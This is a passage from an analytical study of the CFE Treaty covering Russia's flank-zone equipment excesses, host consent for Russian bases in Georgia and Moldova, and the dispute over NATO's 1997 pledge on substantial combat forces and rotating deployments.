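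In 1998 Russia's chief negotiator asked for larger temporary deployments on the flank, but Russia instead received a larger permanent limit for ACVs. The adapted treaty kept Russia's flank subceilings at 1,300 tanks and 1,680 artillery pieces but raised the subceiling for ACVs from 1,380 to 2,140. According to Lachowski, 800 of the original 1,380 ACVs had to be in storage. The new limit had no storage requirement, so the number of ACVs that Russia could keep in active units rose from 580 to 2,140.

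A footnote to the new subceiling barred Russia from exceeding its ACV limit for an exercise or a temporary deployment. Russia appears to have given up this flexibility in exchange for a higher permanent limit. Under the old limit and the ordinary temporary allowance, it could have had 1,621 ACVs in the zone temporarily. Under the new rule, it could keep 2,140 there permanently, without having to report or explain any of them as an excess.

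Russia had a net gain of 519 vehicles. Its neighbours gained a limit that Russia could not lawfully exceed, which was easier to check than a lower limit with a temporary margin. The higher limit also addressed a problem that NATO governments had already acknowledged. In the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), the State Department reported that the alliance did not accept all of Russia's claims about its security needs on the flank, but agreed that the low ACV limit raised "legitimate questions".

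The weakness of the exchange was that Russia gave up its emergency margin in armoured combat vehicles (ACVs), the category where it was most likely to need one in the Caucasus. ACVs carry infantry, and a government fighting insurgents needs a great deal of infantry.

Russia had one other way to keep armoured vehicles in the North Caucasus without counting them against its limits. The treaty does not count armoured personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles that belong to internal security forces, such as interior ministry troops. Article XII of the adapted treaty limits this exemption for infantry fighting vehicles, but Russia could still have had at least 564 uncounted infantry fighting vehicles in these forces (5 percent of its national ceiling for armoured combat vehicles). Official totals for the North Caucasus could therefore be lower than the number of armoured vehicles actually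 there.

### Russian forces on the flank, 1999 to 2001

Lachowski's table compares Russia's flank holdings, compiled from Russian statements to the Joint Consultative Group, with the adapted subceilings of 1,300 tanks, 2,140 ACVs and 1,680 artillery pieces. The temporary allowance above these subceilings was 153 tanks, no ACVs and 140 artillery pieces.

| Date | Holdings (tanks / ACVs / artillery) | Above or below the subceilings (same order) | Would the temporary allowance have covered the excess? |
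|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | 1,493 / 3,534 / 1,985 | +193 / +1,394 / +305 | No, in any category |
| November 2000 | 1,327 / 2,790 / 1,746 | +27 / +650 / +66 | Yes for tanks and artillery, no for ACVs |
| May 2001 | 1,304 / 2,246 / 1,609 | +4 / +106 / −71 | Yes for tanks, no for ACVs |
| December 2001 | 1,294 / 2,044 / 1,557 | −6 / −96 / −123 | No excess |

In October 1999 Russia exceeded the allowance by 40 tanks and 165 artillery pieces, and its ACVs were 65 percent over their subceiling. Even without the ban on a temporary excess in ACVs, Russia would have been 1,153 ACVs over the ordinary allowance of 241. Of the four dates, the ban made a difference only in May 2001, when the ordinary allowance would have covered the remaining excess of 106.

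The exceptional allowance would have come much closer, covering Russia's tanks and artillery throughout and its ACVs from November 2000. But in October 1999, Russia would still have been 671 ACVs over the limit.

Russia also could not have solved the problem by raising its subceiling. Without the consent of all the other parties, it could have added at most 250 ACVs in a five-year period, and another flank state would have had to give up the same number. The limit would then have been 2,390, which is 1,144 fewer than Russia had in the zone in October 1999.

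The adapted treaty also had no category for an excess this large. Russia could not have declared an exceptional deployment in the North Caucasus, because the exceptional allowance did not apply to subceilings. Article VII's rule on automatic conferences, read literally, refers only to territorial ceilings, so even if the treaty had been in force, another government might have had to request an extraordinary conference to discuss the excess.

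### The limits that were in force

In 1999 the limits in force were still those of the 1990 treaty as amended by the Flank Document. They allowed 1,300 tanks, 1,380 ACVs and 1,680 artillery pieces in the redrawn zone. The adapted subceilings never became law.

The tank and artillery limits were the same as in the adapted treaty, so Russia exceeded them by the same amounts. Russia was much further over the legal limit for ACVs, with 2,154 too many in October 1999, 1,410 in November 2000, 866 in May 2001 and 664 in December 2001. When it came within all three adapted subceilings, it was still breaking the ACV limit legally in force. The temporary clause of 1990 could not have covered this excess, because it allowed no more than 241 additional ACVs in one country.

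From 31 May 1999, a separate limit of 1,800 tanks, 3,700 ACVs and 2,400 artillery pieces applied to the larger flank zone of 1990. In October 1999 Russia had 3,534 ACVs in the redrawn zone alone. It would have breached the wider limit as well if it had more than 166 ACVs in the districts that the Flank Document had removed from the zone, which included the Volgograd and Astrakhan oblasts. Lachowski's figures do not cover those districts.

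This gap also makes the later reductions harder to interpret. Between October 1999 and December 2001, the number of ACVs in the redrawn zone fell by 1,490. Some may have returned to distant garrisons, and others may have moved only as far as Volgograd or Astrakhan. The Flank Document limited such moves by allowing no more than 552 ACVs in each of those oblasts, but the adapted treaty had a single subceiling for the redrawn zone and no separate limits for the districts next to it.

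### Russia's explanation and NATO's reply

In the autumn of 1999 Russia said that the conflict in Chechnya had forced it to exceed the flank limits. On 1 November it promised to fulfil all its treaty obligations, including those on flank equipment, and it repeated the promise in the Final Act signed in Istanbul later that month. It then gave the Joint Consultative Group figures showing how far it still exceeded the limits.

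NATO governments signed the adapted treaty anyway but made its entry into force depend on Russian reductions. In a statement reproduced by Disarmament Diplomacy, Clinton welcomed Russia's pledge and said the reductions must come "as soon as possible". He would send the treaty to the Senate only when Russian forces had fallen to its flank levels. In December 1999 NATO's foreign ministers set the broader condition that all parties comply with the treaty's limitations.

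In May 2000 NATO ministers referred to the treaty's "agreed levels" of equipment. Lachowski explains that they meant the higher ceilings in the adapted treaty. So NATO was asking Russia to reduce its ACVs to 2,140, although the limit in force was 1,380.

This was a practical choice, because all thirty parties had just agreed that 1,380 was too low. Demanding that Russia remove another 760 vehicles, only to let it bring them back after ratification, would have been hard to defend. The choice also gave Russia a reason to cut its forces, since the adapted treaty could not take effect without ratification by NATO members. But Russia benefited from the higher limit before the new reporting and inspection rules applied to it.

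By its own figures, Russia met Clinton's condition on the flank in December 2001. The NATO states still would not ratify the treaty until Russia fulfilled its pledges on Georgia and Moldova.

### An open emergency or a breach

In these two years, Russia appears in several ways to have dealt openly with an emergency. It gave a reason for the excess, reported embarrassing figures, promised to reduce its forces, and reported a lower number in every category at each later date. The last tank figure, 1,294, was only six below the subceiling, which suggests that Russian planners were aiming for the subceiling even though it was not legally binding. Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a dissertation that draws extensively on Russian sources, similarly describes Moscow's commitment to the treaty as genuine, not merely propaganda.

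Before the war, NATO members had also tolerated Russia's excess on the flank. According to Lachowski, they did so because it did not affect Central Europe and because they accepted some of Russia's security concerns in the south.

But the war in Chechnya cannot explain the whole excess. Russia had been above its flank limits since 1995, and the American government told the Senate in 1997 that Russia was still legally in excess of them. During the adaptation talks, Russia announced that it would not abide by the Flank Document's limits on ground forces. Lachowski's figures begin in October 1999, so they do not show how many of the extra vehicles arrived because of the war and how many were already there.

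Russia's openness was also partly an obligation, because the Flank Document required it to report its flank holdings every six months, in addition to the annual data exchange, and to accept up to ten extra inspections a year at certain sites. An excess was still unlawful even if Russia reported it to other governments.

The length of the excess also counts against Russia. Russia was still above the adapted subceilings for tanks and ACVs in May 2001, 19 months after the first figures. This was too long for a temporary deployment under the interpretation that the United States had circulated in 1997. The other parties had already moved the limits towards Russia's holdings twice, by redrawing the zone in 1996 and raising the ACV figure in 1999, so Russia had less reason to hurry if it expected a third adjustment.

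The legal case for calling Russia's excess deployment a breach is clearly stronger. Russia exceeded the limits in force in all three categories in 1999 and was still exceeding one of them at the end of 2001. The claim that the excess was temporary is more convincing under the adapted subceilings, since Russia eventually got below them. It is hard to tell whether Russia did so because NATO was withholding ratification or because it needed fewer forces in Chechnya by then.

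A larger allowance would have made Russia's conduct lawful, but it would have exposed Russia's neighbours to the kind of build-up that the flank rules were supposed to prevent. To cover the ACVs that Russia had on the flank in October 1999, the treaty would have needed a temporary margin of 1,394. That is more than six times the total of 220 ACVs allowed to Georgia, which borders Chechnya.

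## Host consent and the Russian bases in Georgia and Moldova

Russia had kept garrisons in Georgia and Moldova since Soviet times. The dispute there was about whether the host governments had agreed to them, unlike in the North Caucasus, where Russia had too much equipment on its own territory. The adapted treaty requires a host's consent for all foreign equipment, even when the host is far below its territorial ceiling. In 1999 Georgia agreed to accept a temporary Russian deployment, and Moldova refused to accept any.

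### The consent rule

Article I, paragraph 3, of the OSCE text allows a party to have treaty-limited equipment on another party's territory only in conformity with international law, with the host's explicit consent, or under a relevant UN Security Council resolution. The host must consent in advance, and its consent must still be in effect. Tolerating a garrison for years therefore does not count as consent.

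Because "or" joins the three conditions, a state could claim that its forces conformed with international law, for example as self-defence, and so needed no consent. Article XIII, paragraph 1 bis, closes most of this gap by applying the rule to stationed forces, transit, exercises and temporary deployments, and by requiring notifications to reflect the host's consent. If a visiting state reported a deployment and the host did not, other governments would have reason to ask whether the host had agreed.

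Neither article sets out what happens if a host withdraws its consent and the forces stay. The visiting state would be in breach from that moment, however few tanks it had there. It could not rely on the temporary allowance, because Article VII gives the host the right to exceed a ceiling. But the treaty sets no deadline for leaving. The host could raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Group or at an extraordinary conference, but neither could make the forces leave.

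The host would also face an awkward choice about whether to keep reporting the foreign equipment. It has to report only equipment that it "permits to be present", so it could stop reporting to show that it no longer consented. But designated-area inspections depend on notice of an excess, so the host might lose those inspections if it stopped. If it kept reporting, the visiting state could cite the notices as evidence of consent, though the host could presumably attach a protest to each one.

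The new consent rule is narrower than the old one in one respect. Article IV of the 1990 treaty forbids a state to station "conventional armed forces" in another without its agreement. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) interprets this as covering forces in general, not just the weapons that the treaty limits. The 1999 agreement replaced that article, and its own consent rule covers only the five categories of equipment. It would not cover a foreign garrison with rifles and trucks but no armour, which is roughly what Russia has in Moldova.

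### A temporary allowance for existing bases

Russia had four bases in Georgia in 1999: Vaziani, near Tbilisi; Gudauta, in the breakaway region of Abkhazia; Batumi, on the Black Sea; and Akhalkalaki, near the Turkish border. In a joint statement of 17 November 1999, attached to the OSCE Final Act, Russia promised to reduce its equipment in Georgia to 153 tanks, 241 ACVs and 140 artillery pieces by the end of 2000. It also promised to remove its equipment from Vaziani, Gudauta and the repair facilities in Tbilisi by the same date, and to close the Vaziani and Gudauta bases by 1 July 2001.

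In return, Georgia agreed to grant Russia a basic temporary deployment at Batumi and Akhalkalaki. Russia could keep exactly as much equipment in Georgia as the basic allowance permitted, so the two governments had sized the remaining bases to fit the treaty's exception for temporary deployments. Georgia could have kept its full entitlement of 220 tanks at home and hosted 153 Russian ones as well.

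Article VII did not prevent this. It does not require a temporary deployment to be new or to respond to a crisis, and it sets no time limit. The exemption for basic deployments already in place when the treaty took effect could also have spared the bases from designated-area inspections.

Under the arrangement, Russia could also have used up Georgia's whole temporary allowance, leaving none for exercises with other countries until some of the Russian equipment left.

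Georgia's government accepted the deployment without the definition of "temporary" that parliament had demanded in 1997. The joint statement set firm dates for closing the Vaziani and Gudauta bases, but for Batumi and Akhalkalaki it required only that the two sides complete talks during 2000 on the "duration and modalities" of the bases' operation.

It is also unclear whether the joint statement amounted to consent. In it, Georgia "undertakes to grant" the right, which suggests that a further step was to come. Russia could argue that Georgia had accepted the bases in principle and only had to agree on the details, while Georgia could argue that it had not given explicit consent to a deployment whose length it had not yet accepted.

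### From stalemate to withdrawal

The talks missed their deadline by more than four years. *NATO Accepts Russian CFE Compliance, But Wants More* (Boese 2002) reports that by September 2002 Georgia wanted the Russian forces gone within three years, while Russia wanted ten years to withdraw them. *Russia Repudiates Istanbul Commitments in JCG Meetings* (Socor 2004), which is sharply critical of Moscow, reports that in November 2004 Russia was proposing to stay for another 11 years, hinted that it might accept eight, and wanted hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for leaving. Russia blamed Georgia for showing no serious intention of reaching an agreement.

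The delay favoured Russia, because its forces could stay while the two sides argued. On 10 March 2005 Georgia's parliament passed a non-binding resolution suggesting that the government force the troops out by the end of the year if there was no agreement by 15 May, according to *Georgia*, a news report from that spring. On 30 May the two foreign ministers signed a preliminary deal to close both bases before the end of 2008. Parliament's pressure may have helped, though Russia had also been citing the cost of relocation, and the timetable gave it more than three years to leave.

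The detailed agreement followed on 31 March 2006. As published in Civil.ge's *Agreement between the Russian Federation and Georgia*, it put the bases in a "regime of withdrawal", which limited them to tasks connected with leaving. Russia could not replace or replenish their weapons, move the bases within Georgia or send out patrols. With small exceptions, new soldiers could arrive only as others left. Russia had to remove the heavy equipment from Akhalkalaki by the end of 2006, close the base there by the end of 2007 and close the Batumi base during 2008.

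This temporary presence was much more strictly limited than Article VII requires, because the Russian force could only shrink and its stay had an end date.

Russia began the withdrawal within weeks. On 13 May 2006, soldiers were loading seven T-72 tanks and other vehicles from Akhalkalaki onto the first train, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia starts military hardware pullout from Georgia* (2006). Russia handed over the Akhalkalaki base in June 2007 and the Batumi base that November, both ahead of schedule.

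In November 2001, four months after the deadline, Russia declared that it had completed its withdrawal from the Gudauta base. Georgia replied that several hundred Russian soldiers were still there, and Russia called them peacekeepers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Weapons Reductions in Moldova*. Socor writes that nobody had inspected the depots by late 2004. In April 2006, Georgia's defence minister still insisted that the base was in use.

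### When the parties disagree about who the host is

In August 2008 Russia fought a war with Georgia, sent in more forces and recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. Many of the forces stayed. The State Department called their presence a continuing violation of the 1990 treaty's host-consent rule, because every party except Russia regarded both regions as Georgian territory.

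After recognizing Abkhazia as a separate state, Russia could argue that Georgia was no longer the host and so had no consent to withdraw. The adapted rule would not have settled the dispute, because it applies to the territory of "another State Party" and does not provide a way to decide whose territory a disputed region is.

Some of the equipment probably came from the restricted flank zone. The State Department concluded from Russian press reports, and from data Russia supplied under a separate exchange, that two units had moved most of their treaty-limited weapons into the two regions. The move would have lowered Russia's own flank total. Under the adapted treaty, the weapons would have counted against Georgia's territorial ceiling. Russia would still have been responsible for any breach, because Article V makes a host responsible only for foreign equipment that it permits.

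### What Russia removed from Moldova

Moldova's case was simpler because its government had renounced temporary deployments altogether. Russia promised in the Final Act to withdraw or destroy its treaty-limited equipment there by the end of 2001, and it finished on 14 November. It removed 364 weapons, destroying 239 of them, including all 108 tanks. Lachowski notes that the OSCE's ministers confirmed the result in December.

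| | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian equipment removed from Moldova | 108 | 131 | 125 |
| Basic temporary allowance | 153 | 241 | 140 |
| Moldova's territorial ceiling | 210 | 210 | 250 |

The Russian equipment would have fitted within the basic allowance in every category. If Moldova had made the same offer as Georgia, Russia could lawfully have kept all of it there under the adapted treaty. Some or all of it might have fitted under Moldova's ordinary ceiling, depending on how much equipment Moldova had itself. The renunciation dealt only with temporary deployments, so Moldova would have had to rely on its right to refuse consent to keep out equipment that fitted under that ceiling.

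Russia had also promised to remove all its troops and ammunition from Moldova by the end of 2002. At the end of 2001, about 42,000 tons of weapons and ammunition remained in Transnistria, a strip of eastern Moldova that separatists have controlled since a war in 1992. The separatists blocked the trains carrying the weapons out and demanded that Russia first write off a $100 million gas debt, according to Boese. Russia removed about 22,000 tons between 2001 and 2004, and then the removals stopped. The Institute of Central Europe in Lublin (IES 2026) writes that Russia itself blocked further removals.

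The depot is still there, near the village of Cobasna. In August 2026 Moldova's intelligence service put the remaining stock at 14,000 tons, of which 2,800 tons still had an effective explosive charge. This total is about 6,000 tons less than the earlier figures imply, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong. IES puts the Russian force guarding the depot at about 750 soldiers. Russia also has a peacekeeping contingent in the region.

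Moldova wants both forces to leave. Since 2005 it has asked for an international mission to replace the peacekeepers, according to the State Department. Valeriu Chiveri, the deputy prime minister responsible for reintegrating Transnistria, said in Moldpres' *Chisinau maintains position on withdrawal of Russian troops* that its demand for withdrawal does not depend on how much ammunition is left. This is sensible because a smaller stockpile could otherwise become an argument for letting the troops stay.

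The heavy weapons held by the separatists' own army were another problem. Socor writes that the Russian army had handed them over. Moldova told the Joint Consultative Group in 2004 that their removal should be part of the Russian withdrawal. Article IV of the adapted treaty lets any party raise the matter when a state cannot control such equipment, but the state is still bound by its obligations. Moldova would therefore have remained partly responsible for weapons it did not control.

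### Whether Russia had met its obligations

Russia set out its legal case at two meetings of the Joint Consultative Group in November 2004. It rejected any link between the treaty and its withdrawal pledges and described the bases as bilateral matters outside the Group's remit. It insisted that Gudauta was closed and that further removals from Moldova depended on progress towards a settlement in Transnistria.

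Part of this case was sound. Russia had removed its declared treaty-limited equipment from Moldova on time, and the withdrawal pledges were political commitments. Socor argues that the Final Act is an integral part of the adapted treaty, but Article I does not list it among the documents that are, and the preamble only takes note of it.

The claim that the bases were a purely bilateral matter is much weaker. In the Final Act, all 30 parties, including Russia, said they intended to review these pledges at the treaty's next review conference. Boese reports in *CFE Review Conference Held; Russian Compliance Urged* that Russia gave assurances at that conference, in 2001, that it would meet them. Whatever the status of the pledges, the 1990 consent rule was legally binding, and Russia could not satisfy it in Moldova by removing the tanks and leaving the soldiers.

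Georgia and Moldova replied in 2004 that the 1999 pledges were unconditional. Moldova called the link to a Transnistrian settlement a "unilateral revision" of those pledges. The United States supported both governments on the need for withdrawal and repeated an offer to help pay for it. Socor complains, however, that the United States did not answer Russia's political arguments and that the European Union said nothing.

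NATO's main leverage over Russia was its members' ability to withhold ratification of the adapted treaty. In July 2002 they told Russia that they accepted its claim to be within the adapted flank limits, but they continued to withhold ratification because of the Russian bases in Georgia and Moldova. As a result, the adapted treaty's requirement of explicit and continuing host consent never took effect.

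Russia still disputes that it was obliged to withdraw its troops from Moldova. In July 2026 its ambassador there, Oleg Ozerov, said the 1999 Istanbul declaration contained only an intention to withdraw, and he tied withdrawal to a settlement of the Transnistrian conflict. Timpul.md's *Oleg Ozerov neagă obligația Rusiei de a-și retrage trupele din Transnistria* (2026) rebuts him by quoting the texts. The 1999 declaration welcomes a Russian commitment to complete the withdrawal by the end of 2002 and attaches no conditions. The words "intention" and "necessary conditions" come from an OSCE document adopted in Porto in 2002, which extended the deadline to the end of 2003. Ozerov's description therefore fits the Porto deadline but not the original commitment. The negotiating format he wants to use to settle the conflict last met in October 2019.

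Russia also argues that its peacekeepers have a valid mandate. In June 2026, Mikhail Galuzin, a deputy foreign minister, called Moldova's demands absurd, groundless and provocative and said the mandate was not exhausted (Lenta.ru, *В МИД тремя словами описали призывы Кишинева вывести части ВС России*, 2026). The State Department had rejected this argument in 2011, saying the 1990 treaty has no exemption for peacekeepers. The adapted treaty does exempt some peacekeeping equipment, but only from territorial ceilings and only under a UN or OSCE mandate. The argument also would not cover the soldiers guarding the depot, because they belong to a separate force.

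Popa (2026) reports in *Moldova apare pentru prima dată în declarația privind retragerea necondiționată* that on 1 December 2026 sixteen states in a south-east European defence forum ended a meeting in Slovenia by calling for an unconditional Russian withdrawal from Transnistria. Moldova can no longer bring a complaint against Russia under the treaty, because Russia has left it.

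## Rotating forces and the pledge on substantial combat forces

Russia objected to American troops in Romania and Bulgaria while NATO governments were pressing it to withdraw its own troops from Georgia and Moldova. Both host governments had agreed to the American presence, so Russia instead cited NATO's 1997 pledge that it did not intend to station substantial combat forces permanently in the countries about to join it. NATO never defined "substantial", and its members later kept forces in the east for years by replacing each unit after a few months.

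### The pledge of 1997

NATO's governing council made the pledge on 14 March 1997. The alliance repeated it in the NATO-Russia Founding Act, a political agreement that the two sides signed on 27 May. In the Act, NATO undertakes that "in the current and foreseeable security environment" it will rely on its ability to reinforce its members rather than on "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces".

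President Yeltsin had asked for reassurance on this point. In a joint statement that spring (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997), he warned that enlargement could lead to a threatening build-up of permanently stationed NATO forces near Russia. Clinton replied that the alliance "contemplates nothing of the kind".

The wording left NATO a good deal of freedom. "Additional" exempted forces that were already abroad, such as the Americans in Germany, and "combat" exempted headquarters and depots. "Substantial" allowed small combat units to stay indefinitely, while "permanent" allowed large ones to deploy temporarily. The reference to the security environment let NATO reconsider if Russia became more threatening. The sentence does not mention new members, although the Act's promise about nuclear weapons does. Both sides still understood it to be about them, because enlargement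 was the reason for the promise.

The Founding Act also expressly permits reinforcement for defence against a threat of aggression, for peace missions and for exercises consistent with the adapted CFE Treaty. NATO reserved the right to build "adequate infrastructure" for these purposes, a qualification that an Arms Control Association analysis highlighted. This infrastructure matters because an ally cannot send a brigade quickly to a country that has no railheads, depots or airfields ready for it.

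The adapted treaty would have limited temporary forces, which the pledge did not. A statement NATO published in December 1998 offered to renounce additional permanent stationing of treaty-limited equipment "provided that we have flexibility in emergency situations". But the adapted treaty never entered into force, so NATO's members had a political promise about permanent forces but no agreed ceiling on the temporary forces in each country.

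Russia promised "similar restraint" in its own deployments in Europe. The Act gives neither side a veto over the other's decisions.

### How a rotation differs from a base

In a continuous rotation, an ally sends a unit for several months and replaces it with another when it leaves, so the amount of equipment in the host country never falls.

Suppose an ally keeps an armoured brigade with 250 ACVs in Poland and replaces it every nine months with another of the same size. Over three years, four brigades serve one tour each. Each tour arguably fits the American interpretation of 1997, under which a temporary deployment could last several months but not years. But Poland's neighbours face 250 allied ACVs for the whole three years, as they would if the first brigade had stayed.

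The adapted treaty's ceilings would have applied equally to the rotation and to a permanent base, because they limit the equipment on a territory. Poland had 1,678 ACVs of its own in January 2015, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2015). If all of them were in Poland, the allied brigade would have brought the total to 1,928, which is below Poland's original ceiling of 2,150. Poland could therefore have hosted the brigade permanently without using any temporary allowance.

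However, 1,928 ACVs is 148 above the lower ceiling of 1,780 that Poland promised in 1999. Under that ceiling, Poland could have used the basic allowance of 241 ACVs for a rotation that it called temporary, but not for a garrison that it openly called permanent.

The treaty's treatment of the brigades would also have depended on how they rotated. If each brigade brought its own vehicles and arrived two weeks before the previous one left, Poland would have 500 allied ACVs during the handover, 398 above the lower ceiling. That is more than the basic allowance, so the depositary would have to call a conference of all the parties every nine months. The ally could avoid these conferences by leaving the vehicles in Poland and flying in new crews, which would keep the excess at 148, even though this arrangement would look more like a base.

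The reporting rules would at least have made the rotation visible. Poland could truthfully have given "nine months" as the estimated duration for the first brigade, but by the fourth, other governments would have had good reason to ask when the series of deployments would end.

The sender can end a rotation more easily than it can close a base. A permanent unit usually brings families and needs housing and schools, but to end a rotation the sender only has to stop sending replacements. In October 2025 the US Army announced that it was bringing a brigade home from Romania without replacing it. This flexibility makes a rotation less reassuring to the host and somewhat less worrying to its neighbours, but the neighbours still have to plan for the same number of vehicles while the rotation lasts.

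### American forces in Romania and Bulgaria

The first serious dispute over the pledge began in 2005. DefenceTalk's *5,000 U.S. Troops to Be Deployed In Bulgaria, Romania* (2005), which reproduces a Radio Liberty report, described an American plan to send some 5,000 troops to Bulgaria and Romania. In December, the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, signed an agreement on the use of bases in Romania. Bulgaria signed a similar agreement, which took effect on 12 June 2006. According to an American *FACT SHEET*, the Bulgarian agreement gave the United States shared use of a training area, two air bases and a storage site.

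Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said the movement of American forces towards Russia's borders called the future of the CFE Treaty into question, according to Space Daily's *US Seeks To Reassure Russia Over New Romanian Military Bases*. An American official told AFP that the Romanian agreement was consistent with the treaty and with "every understanding that NATO has ever made with Russia". AFP described the bases as permanent. The official's claim and AFP's description were at least partly compatible, since the facilities could be permanent even if the combat units using them were not.

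The first deployments were small. About 1,000 soldiers and civilians went to Romania in the summer of 2007 for a two-month exercise built around an artillery battalion from Germany, according to Stars and Stripes (2007). *JTF-East training rotating from Romania to Bulgaria* (Lopez, 2008) reported that about 900 American soldiers trained there for a month a year later. A second article in Stars and Stripes (2007) said that later rotations would probably be brigade-sized and last about six months, though they might not begin "for years".

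Richter's *Return to Security Cooperation in Europe* (2017) is more sympathetic to Russia. Richter, a retired German colonel who took part in arms control talks with Russian officials, writes that the United States stationed rotating combat groups in the two countries in 2007, and that its side called them "not substantial" and rejected Russian requests to negotiate a definition. The refusal gave Russia a legitimate complaint. But "stationed" is a strong word for exercises that lasted one or two months, and in 2007 and 2008 Russia had more reason to object to the plans than to the forces present.

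The adapted treaty would have done little to meet Russia's objection. In January 2010, the earliest date in the British figures, the United States had 100 tanks in the treaty area. Bulgaria was 911 tanks below its ceiling and could have hosted all 100 permanently. Romania was 95 below, so hosting them would have put it only five over its ceiling. Both countries were on the flank and could not host exceptional deployments, but they would not have needed one. Only the 1997 pledge restricted a permanent American brigade there, which is why the meaning of "substantial" mattered so much to Russia.

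### Attempts to define "substantial"

Russia repeatedly raised the lack of a definition of "substantial combat forces". According to WikiLeaks' *cable 07USNATO340*, a leaked American message from 2007, the Russian official Ulyanov complained about this and about the planned bases in Romania and Bulgaria. NATO offered to settle the question in 2008, when its *NAC Statement on CFE* said that the alliance and Russia "will develop a definition" of the term. But the offer was part of a package that also dealt with the Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova. According to an article in Russia in Global Affairs, Russia also demanded the complete abolition of its flank limits and firm guarantees that NATO members would ratify the adapted treaty. The war in Georgia that August made agreement on the package even less likely.

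In December 2009 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, gave NATO a draft agreement that would have banned "significant military forces" in the states that had joined the alliance since 1991. The Moscow Times' *Russia Seeks to Limit New NATO Members* (2010) reported that Moscow wanted to make existing political promises legally binding. NATO was unenthusiastic, partly because "significant" was too vague. That was a fair objection to a binding treaty, but NATO's own word, "substantial", was also vague, and Russia had been asking NATO to clarify it for years.

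The two sides came closest to agreement in informal talks. Richter (2018) reports in *The Implications of the State of Conventional Arms Control for European Security* that delegates in Vienna in 2007 and 2008 generally understood "substantial combat forces" to cover the treaty's five categories of weapon, which would exclude missile defences, short-range ballistic missiles and naval forces. In a 2019 interview with the Russian International Affairs Council, Richter said that he and a Russian delegation had also settled on a size of "around one brigade". He does not describe this as a formal agreement, and his 2018 paper says that the pledge still lacks a definition.

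Neither the Founding Act nor the adapted treaty connects the pledge to the treaty's basic allowance of 153 tanks, 241 ACVs and 140 artillery pieces. Those figures would have been a convenient definition of "substantial combat forces", because negotiators had already accepted them as roughly the equipment of a brigade. Richter's accounts of the talks refer to a brigade but do not give the figures.

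A numerical definition would also have needed a rule for adding up forces across countries. If the limit were one brigade in each country, NATO could permanently station four brigades in Poland and the three Baltic states. If it were one brigade for the whole region, each country could host only about a battalion. The parties would also have had to decide whether rotating units counted. Without a rule that counted them, NATO could respect any limit on permanent forces and still send more brigades on nine-month tours.

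The NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016) summarises a paper by William Alberque on what the pledge meant to the governments that made it. According to the summary, Alberque finds that none of the measures NATO announced in 2014 and 2016 came near the pledge's thresholds. This finding must depend on the negotiating record, since the pledge contains no thresholds. Russia had been refused a definition and was unlikely to accept one that a NATO institution published nearly twenty years later.

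### NATO's rotating forces after 2014

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and intervened in eastern Ukraine. NATO responded that September with regular rotations of allied forces in its eastern members. In July 2016 it decided to send four multinational battlegroups, one each to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Each was a reinforced battalion whose troops would rotate.

The United States sent further forces under a national programme. It had nine tanks in the treaty area in January 2014 and 61 a year later, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. By 2017, Richter writes, it also had an armoured brigade with 250 ACVs in eastern Europe and equipment for another brigade in storage in Central Europe.

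Richter reports that Germany, France and other western European NATO members insisted on respecting the 1997 pledge, while other allies wanted several heavy brigades stationed permanently in the east. NATO kept the battlegroups to about one brigade in total. Unlike Russia, Carnegie Endowment (2017) criticised this as too restrained, arguing that loyalty to the Founding Act was "hobbling" NATO's efforts to build a sustainable deterrent. In its view, such restraint works only if the other side also shows some.

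| Question | Case for the Russian position | Case for the NATO position |
|---|---|---|
| Was the presence permanent? | New units replaced the old ones, so the presence had no end | Each unit left after its tour, and NATO could stop the replacements |
| Was it substantial? | NATO had refused to define the term, and the American brigade came on top of the battlegroups | Four battalions in four countries were about one brigade in all |
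| Did the promise still apply? | Russia had kept its own promise in Kaliningrad and Pskov | Russia had used force against Ukraine, so the security environment of 1997 no longer existed |

Russia had the better argument on permanence. NATO intended the presence to continue, and regularly replacing the soldiers does not make it temporary in any sense that would reassure a neighbour.

The argument about size depends on which forces count. The battlegroups alone fit the limit of about one brigade that Richter describes, but with the American brigade the total was about two. The United States could say it sent its brigade under a national programme, not as part of NATO's deployment. This is a weak defence, because the pledge would mean little if every ally could avoid it by acting separately. Richter warned in 2018 that bilateral stationing would undermine NATO's policy. If the parties had defined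 "substantial" as anything above the basic allowance in one country, the American brigade would have exceeded the ACV figure by nine, assuming all 250 vehicles were in the same place.

NATO's strongest argument was about the security environment. Richter found no substantial permanent reinforcement of Russian ground forces in Kaliningrad or Pskov by 2018, but in the Founding Act Russia had promised restraint in Europe as a whole. It had since taken territory from Ukraine by force and was creating three new divisions near the Ukrainian border, mainly from existing units. NATO could reasonably have declared in 2014 that the condition attached to its pledge no longer held. It instead kept to the pledge as it understood it, so it had to defend the claim that a continuous presence was not permanent.

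The adapted treaty could not have settled this dispute even if it had been in force. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, three of the four countries hosting battlegroups, had never joined the CFE Treaty and so had no territorial ceilings.

### Russia's conditions for ratification

Russia had linked the 1997 pledge to the adapted treaty well before these deployments. When it deposited its ratification on 6 December 2004, it attached a statement by the State Duma, the lower house of parliament (reproduced on Overheid.nl). The Duma listed "exceptional circumstances" that might threaten Russia's supreme interests and lead it to take measures affecting the treaty. These included misuse of temporary deployments, any deployment that "radically alters the balance of forces" with Russia, and failure to keep the commitments in the section of the Founding Act that contains NATO's pledge.

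The adapted treaty lets a host accept more equipment in "exceptional circumstances." The Duma used the same phrase to reserve Russia's right to respond to such equipment, possibly by setting aside parts of the treaty. In both cases, the government invoking the phrase would decide whether it applied. If Poland had declared exceptional circumstances and brought in 459 allied tanks, Russia could have declared exceptional circumstances in response.

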